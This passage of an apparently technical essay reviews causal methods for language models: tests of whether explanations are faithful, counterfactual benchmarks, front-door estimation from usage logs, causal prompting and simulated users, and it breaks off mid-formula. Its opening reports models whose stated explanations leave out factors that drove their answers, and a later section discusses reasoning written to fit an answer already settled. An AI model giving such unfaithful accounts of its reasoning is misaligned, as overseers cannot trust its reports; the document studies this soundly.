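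The effects of individual concepts are more informative. In the bake sale question, the GPT models nearly always answered "undetermined" and cited the question's ambiguity. When GPT-4o edited the question to remove the men's wealth, they often picked the man who needed help, although the question was no less ambiguous. The mention of wealth had evidently made them cautious, probably because of safety training, but their explanations left this out. In a medical question about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, Claude never cited her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect on its answers (0.32). It nearly always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, whose effects were 0.10 or less.

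A single score can hide such omissions. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake sale question even though it almost never cited wealth, which had the second-largest effect on its answers. Because the score is a correlation, it also doesn't reflect the absolute size of the effects. On a question about who is productive in an office, GPT-4o scored 0.80 although none of the three concepts had an effect above 0.03. It cited the people's activities every time, so it scored well for naming a cause that hardly influenced its answers.

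### When an edit changes more than one thing

These calculations identify an effect only if each edit changes the intended concept and nothing else. Writing Z for the concept and z′ for its new value, the assumption is

P(Y | edited question) = P(Y | do(Z = z′), everything else in the question fixed)

Matton and colleagues draw a graph in which a hidden state of the world, H, causes all the concepts in a question, which may also affect one another. Changing one concept while holding the others fixed cuts these connections, so H does not confound the concept's measured effect on the answer. This works only if the concepts can be separated and the editor changes just the intended one.

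In a question about a Black man and a White woman, one of whom was trying to buy drugs, GPT-4o also swapped their genders when it edited their races. Matton and colleagues noticed this and renamed the concept "social identities". The new label was accurate, but the effect of race alone remained unknown.

An edit can also miss a fact's effect when another fact in the question conveys similar information. Suppose a medical question gives a patient's weight and also describes her as severely underweight. Removing either fact leaves the other, so the answer stays the same and both facts appear to have no effect. An explanation that cites them then looks unfaithful. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails on correlated concepts, and suggest editing several at once.

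Arcuschin and colleagues use a language model to discard features when editing them changes too much else, but some odd combinations remain. For example, the loan pair described above includes a Hindu applicant called Miguel Garcia, and part of the measured effect could come from how unusual that profile is.

In 2021, Feder and colleagues considered it intractable in most cases to change just one concept in a text. They also pointed out that a classifier could probably still identify a politician from the rest of an article after the politician's name was deleted. Their method, CausaLM, therefore removed the concept from the network's representation of the text. It did this by training a copy of the network until a classifier could no longer recover the concept from the copy's internal states. Language models have since made text easier to edit, but a fluent edit may still change more than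 its author intended.

### Counterfactuals with the noise held fixed

Testing how well such methods work requires texts whose true counterfactuals are known. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) obtain such texts by writing the SCM themselves. *LIBERTy* covers three tasks: predicting whether a nurse will experience violence at work, diagnosing an illness from a forum post, and rating a job applicant's personal statement. The SCM's equations generate the concept values, and GPT-4o turns them into a text.

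In the nursing task, for example, age has three levels, 0 (24 to 32), 1 (34 to 44) and 2 (46 to 55). So has experience: 0 (4 to 9 years), 1 (10 to 19) and 2 (20 to 25). The rule is

experience := round(0.8 × age + U), kept between 0 and 2

where U is random noise. Take a nurse in the oldest group whose U happens to be −0.6. Then 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 = 1, or 10 to 19 years. To find out what would have been different had this nurse been in the middle group, Toker and colleagues follow a three-step procedure due to Pearl.

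1. Infer the noise behind the original case: U = −0.6.
2. Intervene: set age to 1.
3. Recompute everything that depends on age with the old noise: 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 = 0.2, which rounds to 0, or 4 to 9 years.

The nurse still has a short career for their age. A fresh draw of U near its average would have given a career of 10 to 19 years, changing the nurse's luck as well as their age. The new values then affect the nurse's licence, seniority and risk of violence.

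The first step is usually the difficult one. Knowing only this nurse's age and experience, someone could narrow U to between −1.1 and −0.1, which is compatible with either 4 to 9 or 10 to 19 years of experience in the middle group. Toker and colleagues avoid the problem by recording every U as they generate the data.

Randomness in the text also has to be controlled. If GPT-4o sampled its words at random, the second text could differ from the first for irrelevant reasons. GPT-4o therefore always picks the most likely token, and variety comes from two further inputs, an invented personality and a template, which stay the same in the counterfactual.

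In *LIBERTy*, changing a person's age may also change their experience, so the comparison measures the total effect of age on the model's prediction. Matton's *Walk the Talk?* holds experience fixed and measures the direct effect of age, because an explanation should cite what influenced the answer directly. An edit that changes both age and experience can therefore suit a measurement of the total effect but not of the direct effect.

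Toker and colleagues tested eight methods that estimate a concept's influence without using the model's own explanations. The table shows four of them, and the figures for the first three are averages over five models. The second column shows how far the estimates were from the true effects, and the third shows how often the method correctly ordered two effects by size.

| Method | Error (0 is best) | Correct order (1 is best) |
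|---|---|---|
| Compare with a similar text, matched by a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Compare with a similar text, matched on predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Have a language model edit the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erase the concept from the network's internal states | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The last method, a relative of CausaLM, applied only to the diagnosis task and to three of the models. Editing by a language model, which had done best on an earlier benchmark, ranked the effects about as well as chance. People had also made small edits to write that benchmark's reference texts, so a language model that edited the way people do would score well whether or not it got the causal effect right.

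But the new benchmark favours matching. The matched texts come from the same equations as the test cases, while the editing model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) was given neither the equations nor data from them. It could only guess how much less experience a nurse should have when made ten years younger. Toker and colleagues also tried four prompts for the editing model on the job-applicant task and adopted one that lets dependent concepts vary. They call it the best of the four, though in their results the prompt to hold all other concepts fixed had a slightly lower error (0.54 against 0.57). Both prompts did much worse than the best matching method.

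The poor result for edits is therefore a reason to be cautious about total effects, but less so about the direct effects that Matton and colleagues estimate. The reference texts also contain some errors. Human readers could find or infer 94 percent of the intended concept values in them, but only 85 percent in the job applicants' statements.

### Graphs of the concepts a model reports

Toker and colleagues knew their graph because they had written it. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, try to learn one that describes how a model gets from a text to an answer:

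text → concepts → answer

The model classifies a set of texts, then proposes concepts that distinguish the classes. For each text, it labels every concept with the classes that concept supports. In a patient's description, for instance, the model might label "headache" as supporting migraine and sinusitis but not influenza.

The original texts contain too few combinations of concepts to learn a graph from, so the model writes more texts. Starting from one text, it changes one concept at a time over 11 rounds, and each accepted text becomes the starting point for the next change. The procedure accepts a text if the model's own labels show the intended change and no more than one or two other concepts have changed. An algorithm then infers the graph's arrows from the dependences in the enlarged dataset.

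Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues have no true graph to compare with, so they check whether a variable's direct causes in the learned graph predict it well. Across three models and three tasks, the direct causes of the answer predicted it with 63 to 84 percent accuracy, 2 to 8 points above the average for other sets of concepts. That average is fairly easy to beat because it includes very small sets, but the direct causes also usually ranked among the three best sets. On the diagnosis task from *LIBERTy*, the models recovered the symptoms that Toker and colleagues had built in, which is better evidence that the concepts are sensible but doesn't show that the graph's arrows are right.

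The arrows depend on strong assumptions. The algorithm infers them from independences, so it needs the causal faithfulness assumption. The graph has no arrow directly from the text to the answer, so the text can affect the answer only through concepts on the model's list. The rule for accepting new texts rejects those in which changing one concept changes many others, although such texts would be the best evidence that the concepts depend on one another.

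There is also a circularity, because the same model gives the answers, lists the concepts, labels them, writes the new texts and checks them. When it labels a headache as evidence for migraine, it may already have settled on migraine and be describing the headache to fit. The true structure would then be

label ← H → answer

with H the model's early belief, and the labels would predict the answer well without having caused it. The method can't discover this, since it allows no arrow into the answer except from a concept. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that the model's reports about itself may be unfaithful and suggest checks by people or by other models.

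Such checks would catch bad labels and bad edits, but not a concept that the model never listed. In the bake-sale example, GPT-4o never cited the two men's wealth as a reason, but it listed wealth when Matton and colleagues asked it to name every concept in the question. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues ask only for concepts that distinguish the model's classes, so the list could omit an influence that the model doesn't recognise.

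## Estimating effects past a hidden confounder: usage logs and prompting

In the experiments so far, a researcher changed a text and ran the model again. A company that wants to know which of two models serves its users better may have only a log of which model each user chose and how they rated the output. It can run the models again, but it can't repeat the users' choices and ratings. If a hidden trait affects both the choice and the rating, the company can't adjust for this confounder, but the front-door formula can sometimes still estimate the effect of the choice on the rating by using a mediator between them.

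### The front-door formula

Let A be the model a user chooses (1 or 0), M whether its output is good (1) or poor (0), and Y the user's rating, from 0 to 1. H is a hidden trait, say enthusiasm for new technology, which half of the users have. The graph is

A → M → Y,  A ← H → Y

The following numbers are invented. Enthusiasts (H = 1) choose model 1 with probability 0.8, and other users choose it with probability 0.2. Model 1 produces a good output with probability 0.7, and model 0 with probability 0.5. Ratings average 0.2 + 0.4M + 0.3H.

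In the log, 80 percent of model 1's users are enthusiasts, so its ratings average 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.72. Model 0's ratings average 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.46, so the raw difference is 0.26. If the company gave everyone the same model, half of its users would be enthusiasts whichever model it picked, and the average would be 0.63 for model 1 and 0.55 for model 0. The true effect is 0.08, and the other 0.18 arises because enthusiasts favour model 1 and rate generously.

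An analyst who can't see H can still get 0.08 from the log, in three steps.

1. Find the effect of A on M. The only other path between them, A ← H → Y ← M, has a collider at Y, which blocks it. The log therefore gives the right probabilities of a good output, 0.7 and 0.5.
2. Find the effect of M on Y. The back-door path M ← A ← H → Y runs through A, so the analyst can adjust for A. She averages the ratings of good outputs over the two models, weighted by how many users chose each (half and half), and does the same for poor outputs.
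3. Combine the two. Since A affects Y only through M, the effect of A is the change it makes to M multiplied by the change M makes to Y.

The second step uses four averages from the log.

| Output | Rating by model 1's users | Rating by model 0's users | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Poor | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.35 |

The estimates are 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.63 for model 1 and 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.55 for model 0, which are the true values. In general,

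E[Y | do(A = a)] = Σ_m P(m | a) Σ_a′ E[Y | m, a′] P(a′)

where a is the model whose value the analyst wants and a′ runs over all the models that users chose.

*Finding and Listing Front-door Adjustment Sets* (2022) gives the standard conditions. M must lie on every directed path from A to Y, no back-door path from A to M may be open, and A must block every back-door path from M to Y. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) describes graphs that violate them but for which the front-door formula still holds.

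The first condition can easily fail. Suppose users see the model's name and rate model 1 higher by 0.1 whatever it writes. The true effect is then 0.18, but the formula still returns 0.08 because it includes only the effect that passes through M.

The formula also requires overlap (also called positivity). Each model must have produced each kind of output, or the table will have an empty cell. For a treatment with two values, *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) writes the requirement as 0 < P(A = 1 | M = m) < 1 for every m. It adds that empirical researchers have rarely used the front-door criterion, and social scientists hardly at all, probably because its conditions are hard to meet. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (2024) shows that most causal effects are not identifiable without some positivity assumption.

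### Users who choose their own model

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, study the same problem with real text as the output. A reader who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and then rate it highly, and the difficulty of a software project may affect both which coding assistant a programmer uses and whether its code works. Their graph adds the instruction I, which here includes any documents or files that the model receives:

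I → A, M, Y;  A → M → Y;  A ← H → Y

The method combines three sources of data: a large log, a small experiment that assigns models at random, and replays of each model on saved instructions. It relies on five assumptions.

1. In the experiment, chance alone decides which model a user gets, so the choice is unrelated to H.
2. Replaying a model gives outputs with the same probabilities as real use, and only outputs that the experiment could also have contained.
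3. The log and the experiment measure the same outcome, and a given user would rate a given output the same way in either, or if the company imposed the model on everyone.
4. Once the instruction and the model are fixed, H has no influence on the output.
5. The experiment covers the same mix of instructions as the population of interest.

Their theorem states that the experiment and the replays together identify the value of every model in the experiment. Write r(i, m) for the average rating, in the experiment, of output m to instruction i. The theorem is then

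E[Y | I = i, do(A = a)] = Σ_m P(m | i, a) r(i, m)

where the replays supply P(m | i, a). The proof has four steps.

1. Random assignment makes H independent of A for a given instruction, and the fourth assumption makes H independent of M once A is also fixed. Together they make H independent of A and M jointly. The people who received a particular output are therefore a fair sample of everyone with that instruction, and r(i, m) contains no self-selection.
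2. By the third assumption, r(i, m) would also be the average rating if the company imposed the model.
3. By the second assumption, replays show how often model a produces each output. Weighting r(i, m) by those frequencies gives the model's value for instruction i.
4. By the fifth assumption, averaging over the experiment's instructions gives its value for the whole population.

In the earlier example, r is 0.75 for a good output and 0.35 for a poor one, and replays supply the 0.7 and 0.5.

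The average rating in each randomised group equals the value of that group's model, so the experiment alone identifies the value of every model in it. The theorem covers only those models, so Jin and Syrgkanis overstate when they write that identification requires both the experiment and the replays. Replays do make the estimate more precise. With 20 models and 20 randomised ratings, each model has one rating on average, but a scoring rule learned from all 20 ratings can apply to every model's outputs.

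### Whether the log could be enough

Jin and Syrgkanis also write that without randomisation "identification is impossible" however large the log. Their own graph suggests otherwise. Given the instruction, M carries the whole effect of A on Y, H does not reach M except through A, and A blocks the path from M back to H. These are the front-door conditions, and as *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* notes, it is enough for them to hold conditionally on observed variables. The log alone would then give

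E[Y | I = i, do(A = a)] = Σ_m P(m | i, a) Σ_a′ E[Y | i, m, a′] P(a′ | i)

provided that every output could have come from every model that users choose for that instruction. The inner sum equals r(i, m), the quantity that the experiment was supposed to supply. It averages over the people who chose each model in proportion to their numbers, which restores the full mix of hidden traits.

The paper's appendix doesn't rule out applying the front-door formula to the log. It correctly states that the average rating of a given output in the log, E[Y | i, m], differs from r(i, m). In the invented example, 58 percent of good outputs came from model 1, whose users are mostly enthusiasts, so good outputs average 0.765 in the log instead of 0.75. Using the log's averages would give an effect of 0.0875. But this calculation ignores which model produced each output. The front-door formula, which the appendix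 doesn't cover, gives the correct effect by conditioning on the model and then averaging over models.

A lack of overlap is a much better reason for wanting an experiment. Suppose the two models have such different styles that no text could have come from both. Half of the table's cells are then empty, and the log shows only that model 1's texts have an average rating of 0.72 and model 0's an average of 0.46. The texts might account for the entire difference of 0.26. It is also possible that users don't care about the texts and that enthusiasm adds about 0.43 to a rating. The share of enthusiasts differs by 60 percentage points between the models, so enthusiasm alone would also produce a difference of 0.6 × 0.43 ≈ 0.26. The log would be the same in both cases.

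Real models come close to this extreme. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), a classifier identified which model wrote a text with up to 99 percent accuracy for many combinations of models from different developers. Closely related models were harder to tell apart, and accuracy fell to 59.8 percent across the Qwen2.5 family. The usage log of a company that offers several sizes of one model may therefore have some overlap.

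A language model that samples from its full distribution gives every text some probability, so overlap holds and an infinite log would suffice, but in practice the probabilities are too small to be useful. If model 0 gives each token of a 130-token summary half the probability that model 1 does, it is 2¹³⁰, or about 10³⁹, times less likely to write that summary. Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens, which makes some probabilities exactly zero. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) draws a similar distinction for texts that contain confounders. The effect is not identifiable if overlap fails in the process that generated the data, whereas if overlap fails only because the recorded text has so much irrelevant detail, the effect is still identifiable but the estimates are very imprecise.

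An analyst could reduce each text to a few features, such as its length, tone and correctness, since different models often produce texts with the same features. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) takes a similar approach to a back-door problem, using a representation of the text that keeps the information about confounders and discards enough of the rest to restore overlap. In the front-door formula, though, M must carry the whole effect of the model on the rating. If users also care about a feature that M leaves out, the formula misses the effect that passes through that feature, as it missed the effect of the model's name. Adding features to M reduces this risk but makes overlap more likely to fail.

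The experiment has a milder version of the same problem. A long summary is unlikely to occur in it twice, so an analyst has to predict r(i, m) from similar texts. But the experiment's ratings are free of self-selection, so she can pool the texts of all the models. With the log, she would have to predict how model 0's users would rate a text that only model 1 would write, and she could not check the prediction against any data.

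### Conversations with more than one turn

Everything above depends on the fourth assumption, that the user's hidden traits do not affect the output. This assumption fails in a conversation, because a user's expertise affects their second message, which affects the model's second reply. If M is the result of the whole conversation, the graph gains an arrow H → M. Jin and Syrgkanis therefore restrict their framework to single replies by systems without memory.

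In the invented example, suppose the probability of a good result is now 0.4 + 0.2A + 0.2H, so that enthusiasts, who write better follow-up messages, get better results from either model. If the company assigned everyone the same model, good results would still occur with probability 0.7 or 0.5, depending on the model, and the true effect would still be 0.08. But the frequencies in the log are 0.76 and 0.44, because they now partly reflect who chose each model. The front-door formula returns 0.14 instead of 0.08.

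Combining the experiment with replays also gives a wrong estimate, though the error is smaller. Even with random assignment, good results come disproportionately from enthusiasts, which inflates the ratings of good results. With perfect replays, which would need someone to play the user, the estimate would be 0.0925. The plain difference between the randomised groups is still 0.08.

Adding the user's second message to the instruction doesn't help, because that message responds to the first reply and is therefore an effect of the model choice. A system that remembers earlier conversations can violate the assumption even in its first reply. The company can fix this case by saving the memories with the instruction, because the variable I then contains everything about the user that the model received.

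### Results for summaries and software patches

Jin and Syrgkanis tested several ways of combining the sources on two tasks. The first used 48 news articles and 20 summarisation systems, 16 of them based on Google's Gemma 3 models. The summaries were real, and a language model scored each for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness. The researchers simulated the users by inventing four types of reader who weighted those scores differently, and a rule for which system each type tended to choose. They then drew both the "log" and the "experiment" from the stored summaries.

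The table shows regret on a scale from 0 to 1. Regret is how much worse the recommended system's summary was than the best one available for the same article.

| Log entries | Randomised ratings | Log alone | Experiment alone | Both, with weights tuned on the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0128 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0128 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0123 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
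| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0123 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

The log helped when randomised ratings were scarce and made no useful difference when there were 200. The differences are small and noisy. The method in the experiment-only column ignores the log, so its regret with 20 ratings should not depend on the log's size, but it was 0.0170 for one log size and 0.0140 for the other.

The log alone also did nearly as well as anything else, although it is biased in theory. Confounding apparently did little harm to recommendations here. It probably did more harm under a second scoring rule, under which each type of reader cared mostly about a favourite quality and rewarded only near-perfect summaries. Averaged over the same four budgets, regret was then 0.0376 for the experiment alone, 0.0423 for the combination and 0.0477 for the log alone. Jin and Syrgkanis also estimated how good each system was on average.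 The log alone, with 20,000 entries, had a typical error of 0.048, compared with 0.060 for the experiment alone, with 800 ratings. Using those 800 ratings to correct the log's estimates reduced the error to 0.031.

The second task used real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, and patches that coding agents had written for them. Program tests showed whether each patch worked. Jin and Syrgkanis again invented the users, the log of 2,000 choices and the experiment of 100. One of their methods uses the log only to learn a compact description of a patch, then uses the experiment to learn how to score that description. When the reward depended only on qualities such as a patch's size and focus, this method had 0.0039 lower regret than the better of two methods that use the log's outcomes. Its regret was 0.0415 higher when the reward gave full weight to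 whether the patch worked, because the description contained little information about that. In 20 of the 25 versions of the reward, the best method beat the runner-up by less than 0.0015.

Jin and Syrgkanis acknowledge that neither task tests the theorem. They generated the log and the experiment by rules that satisfy its assumptions, so the results can only help to choose between methods when those assumptions hold. It is unknown whether real users satisfy them, and Jin and Syrgkanis recommend a live randomised trial before deciding whether to deploy.

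### Chain of thought as the mediator

A group of prompting methods applies the front-door formula within a single model. Their inventors start from the observation that language models pick up misleading associations in training, for example between a phrase in a question and a particular answer. They treat this bias as a hidden confounder H of the prompt I and the answer Y, and the chain of thought C as the mediator:

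I → C → Y,  I ← H → Y

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Prompting*, published the original version. Their formula is the one above with new letters,

P(Y | do(I = i)) = Σ_c P(c | i) Σ_i′ P(Y | c, i′) P(i′)

and the procedure estimates its two parts separately.

1. The model answers the question many times with some randomness. A second network turns each chain of thought into a vector, and an algorithm groups similar vectors into clusters. One chain represents each cluster, and the cluster's share of all the chains estimates P(c | i).
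2. For each representative chain, the program searches a training set for flawed reasoning that resembles it. It shows the model these examples with their corrections and asks it several times to improve the chain and answer again. The share of each answer estimates the inner sum.
3. The program multiplies the two shares, adds up the products for each answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

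Suppose 12 of 20 chains fall in one cluster and 8 in another. After revision, the first cluster gives answer B 40 percent of the time and the second always gives B. B's total is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64, so B is selected even though the larger cluster gives it less than half the time.

With Llama 3, this raised accuracy on GSM8K word problems to 88.0 percent, from 82.4 percent for a simple majority vote over sampled answers. On a harder set of maths problems, accuracy rose from 56.6 to 62.8 percent. *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to reviews that imply an opinion without stating it, such as "the wait time was endless". With GPT-3.5, the adapted method's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on such restaurant reviews was 67.6, compared with 54.3 for the best alternative.

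*Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to questions that come with documents. The documents may influence both the question and the reasoning, so the formula conditions on them. The program finds the five names or terms in the documents most relevant to the question, replaces four at a time with alternatives, and has the model reason again from each altered version. It favours answers whose reasoning keeps its general form but reaches a different conclusion when the documents change. The tests used Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, both now several generations old. Over four sets of questions, Llama 3 gave exactly the right answer 40.6 percent of the time with this method, compared with 37.9 percent with *Causal Prompting* and 36.3 percent with a majority vote. With GPT-3.5 the figures were 48.4, 46.3 and 45.3 percent.

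### What could confound a question

A confounder has to affect the treatment, which here is the prompt chosen by the person running the test. What a model learned in training can't affect which question a researcher takes from a dataset, so there is no arrow H → I. The bias is real, but it is part of how the model turns a prompt into an answer. If a model tends to answer "Jaret" to a certain question because of a misleading association, that tendency is part of the question's causal effect on the model's answer.

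The probabilities in the formula come from the model that the researcher is prompting, not from the world that produced the training text, where a topic may well confound questions and replies.

A researcher can intervene on the prompt by setting it to a chosen text, which is exactly what the do-operator means. Ren and colleagues explain this, but only after calling such an intervention impossible, and Zhao and colleagues describe the question as fixed and not open to intervention. Since the researcher sets the prompt, P(Y | do(I)) equals P(Y | I), and anyone can estimate it by running the model repeatedly and counting the answers. A majority vote picks the answer with the highest estimated probability. If a method regularly gives better answers than a large vote on the same prompt, it must be estimating something other than the effect of the prompt on the answer.

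The front-door conditions would be doubtful even if H did affect the prompt. They require C to carry the whole effect of I on Y, but Bao and colleagues found this in only 4 of their 24 model-task pairs. Zhang and colleagues cite the same work as evidence for H, because the answer need not follow from the chain of thought. But if the answer doesn't depend on the chain, C is a poor mediator. The conditions also require that H have no arrow into C. Zhang and colleagues leave this arrow out to simplify the graph, explaining that models often reason correctly at first and go wrong only in the last step. The graph would need the arrow for a model that settles on an answer early and writes reasoning to support it. In the conversation example, an arrow of this kind was enough to change 0.08 to 0.14.

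The calculations also depart from the formula. The inner sum should average over other prompts while keeping the reasoning fixed. Zhang and colleagues approximate this average with one prompt that contains the most similar worked corrections, and they leave the question unchanged. Zhao and colleagues drop the sum over questions because their question is fixed, which leaves (with e for the documents)

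Σ_e P(e) Σ_c P(c | i, e) P(Y | c, i, e) = Σ_e P(e) P(Y | i, e)

The right-hand side is the ordinary probability of the answer, averaged over documents, so it does not correct for H. The same calculation in the two-model example gives 0.7 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.44 = 0.72, the raw average for model 1, and brings back the misleading difference of 0.26. The paper's program then replaces P(Y | c, i, e) with the share of answers that change when the documents change. This is a reasonable way to find answers that depend on the documents, but the share is not the probability of any answer.

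### Better answers without the causal explanation

These methods could raise accuracy for ordinary reasons. They give the model a second attempt, and the versions by Zhang and by Ren also show it examples of mistakes with their corrections, which majority voting does not. The version by Ren and colleagues runs the model 60 times per question, 20 to produce the first set of chains and 40 to revise them.

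Ren and colleagues also tried choosing the worked examples at random, which removes the part of the procedure that is supposed to approximate the inner sum. On all restaurant reviews, the F1 score fell only from 94.6 to 93.5, compared with 90.7 for a majority vote. On laptop reviews, it fell from 87.1 to 85.7, compared with 79.1 for the vote. Most of the improvement over the majority vote therefore did not depend on choosing examples the way the causal argument recommends.

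The size of the improvement also varies a lot between papers. Zhao and colleagues reran *Causal Prompting* as one of their comparisons. The figures below are the percentages of questions GPT-3.5 answered exactly right in two sets that require combining several facts.

| Questions and source | One chain of thought | Majority vote | *Causal Prompting* |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Zhang and colleagues | 11.7 | 41.6 | 58.2 |
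| HotpotQA, Zhao and colleagues | 43.9 | 51.0 | 51.1 |
| MuSiQue, Zhang and colleagues | 41.4 | 46.3 | 50.1 |
| MuSiQue, Zhao and colleagues | 26.2 | 33.4 | 33.8 |

The method beat the vote on HotpotQA by 16.6 points in the original paper but by only 0.1 in the later one. The original baseline of 11.7 percent is suspiciously low, perhaps because the model often answered in a format that the scoring did not accept. On Llama 3, however, the method's advantage on HotpotQA was about 6 points in both papers.

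The best evidence that *Causal Prompting* reduces bias comes from questions altered to mislead models that rely on superficial cues. On the altered questions in a sentiment task, Llama 3's accuracy was 78.7 percent with *Causal Prompting* and 73.5 percent with majority voting. On the original questions, *Causal Prompting* did slightly worse (79.8 percent against 80.6). Its advantage was also larger on the altered questions in two other tasks, so the method probably makes models less dependent on such cues. But the worked corrections of similar mistakes in its prompts could have the same effect without any confounder or mediator. A researcher could test this by giving majority voting the same corrections and the same number of runs, then measuring how much of the advantage remained.

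## Experiments on simulated users whose hidden traits shift

In a usage log, people's hidden preferences can influence which treatment they get. Simulated users may not avoid this problem, even though the researcher assigns the treatment. She describes a person to a language model, gives the treatment to one copy of that person and the alternative to another, and compares their answers. But the two copies can end up as different people, as Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University point out in *The Illusion of Intervention* (May 2026).

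Their example is a test of two health coaches, in which a language model plays a 30-year-old man who talks to one of them. The first coach discusses exercise and physical condition in technical terms, and the second speaks more generally. The description doesn't specify how fit the man is, so the model may infer it from the coach's manner and play a serious athlete with the first coach and a less active man with the second. If the second man reports higher satisfaction, his coach may be better, or he may be easier to please.

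### One formula with two populations

Let A be the coach (1 for technical, 0 for general), L the description in the prompt, H the traits that the description leaves out, and Y the man's rating of the coach. In a trial with real people, the coach can't change what the participants were like beforehand. The average rating is then

E[Y | do(A = a), L] = Σ_h E[Y | A = a, H = h, L] P(h | L)

With simulated users, the mix of hidden traits can depend on the coach:

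E[Y | A = a, L] = Σ_h E[Y | A = a, H = h, L] P(h | a, L)

Only the last factor differs, but it can reverse the conclusion. The following numbers are invented, with ratings out of 10.

| | Technical coach | General coach |
|---|---|---|
| Rating by an athlete | 6 | 5 |
| Rating by a less active man | 8 | 8 |
| Share of athletes among the simulated men | 70% | 10% |

Suppose 40 percent of real men who fit the description are athletes. In a trial, the technical coach would average 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.2 and the general coach 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8, so the technical coach would lead by 0.4 points. In the simulation, the technical coach averages 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 8 = 6.6 and the general coach 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.7. The technical coach seems worse by 1.1 points, although neither athletes nor non-athletes prefer the general coach.

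Lin and colleagues call the shift in H user drift, and split the error it causes into two parts, one for each coach. Each part compares the same coach's averages with the two populations. The technical coach averages 6.6 with the men the model imagined for him and would average 7.8 with the general coach's men, a difference of −1.2. The general coach would average 5.9 with the technical coach's men and averages 7.7 with his own, a difference of −1.8. The bias is the average of the two differences, −1.5. Subtracting it from the observed difference between the coaches, −1.1, gives the true effect of 0.4.

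This calculation takes an even mix of the two simulated groups as the population of interest. Athletes make up 10 percent of one group and 70 percent of the other, so they make up 40 percent of the mix, which happens to match their share of the real men. If only 20 percent of the real men were athletes, the true effect would be 0.2, and removing the drift would still leave an error.

### Why the model imagines a different man

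In the world that produced the training text, a man is athletic or not before he meets a coach, and his fitness affects which coach he chooses. The model instead receives the man's description and the coach's words first, then generates what such a man would say.

Suppose that in the training text 87.5 percent of the athletes have technical coaches, and 25 percent of the less active men do. By Bayes' rule, the share of athletes among men with a technical coach is

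(0.4 × 0.875) / (0.4 × 0.875 + 0.6 × 0.25) = 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70

and the same calculation for a general coach gives 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.10. These are the shares in the table, so a model could produce the drift simply by predicting its training text well. Lin and colleagues accordingly expect better models to drift more. The model is making the same mistake as in the example of the two boxes, where it treated its own choice of box as evidence of where the prize was.

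The paper's subtitle calls such an experiment "an observational study", which is true of the training text but only an analogy for the simulation. In the world the text describes, H is a confounder, A ← H → Y. In the simulation, the researcher sets A, so no arrow points into it, and H is a mediator, A → H → Y. The difference of −1.1 correctly measures the coach's effect on the model's output, but it is a poor estimate of the coach's effect on a man whose hidden traits stay the same. Assigning the coaches at random would not fix this, because the researcher already controls who gets which coach.

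Researchers had used the idea that a model infers something hidden from its context well before they applied it to simulated users. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used it to explain how a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 continues with "Polish". In their account, every training document has a latent concept, such as the format of a short biography, that governs what tends to follow what. A model that predicts documents well has to infer the concept, and it does the same with a prompt:

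P(output | prompt) = Σ_concept P(output | concept, prompt) P(concept | prompt)

If the concept is the kind of man and the prompt is his description plus the coach's words, this is the second of the two formulas above. Xie and colleagues proved that, in a simplified world, the right concept comes to dominate as the examples accumulate. This holds if each example provides enough information about the concept to outweigh the confusion caused by the prompt's format, since a list of unrelated examples doesn't look like a normal document. Small networks that they trained on artificial documents from this simplified world also learned from examples, and the latent concepts in the documents were crucial to this.

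The account has fared badly as a literal description of large models. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a property that any Bayesian reasoner must have when the order of the data is irrelevant. Its prediction should stay the same on average if it first generates further data itself, because those data contain no new information. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this in some settings, mainly when they generated long sequences. A model simulating a user in a long conversation also conditions on the replies it has invented, so the user's traits might shift even if the other party says nothing informative.

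A looser version has done much better. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave models up to 128 examples of answers in the style of a persona, such as a narcissist, and measured how often they then answered in the same style. They modelled the log odds that the model assigns to the persona after N examples as

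b + γN^(1−α)

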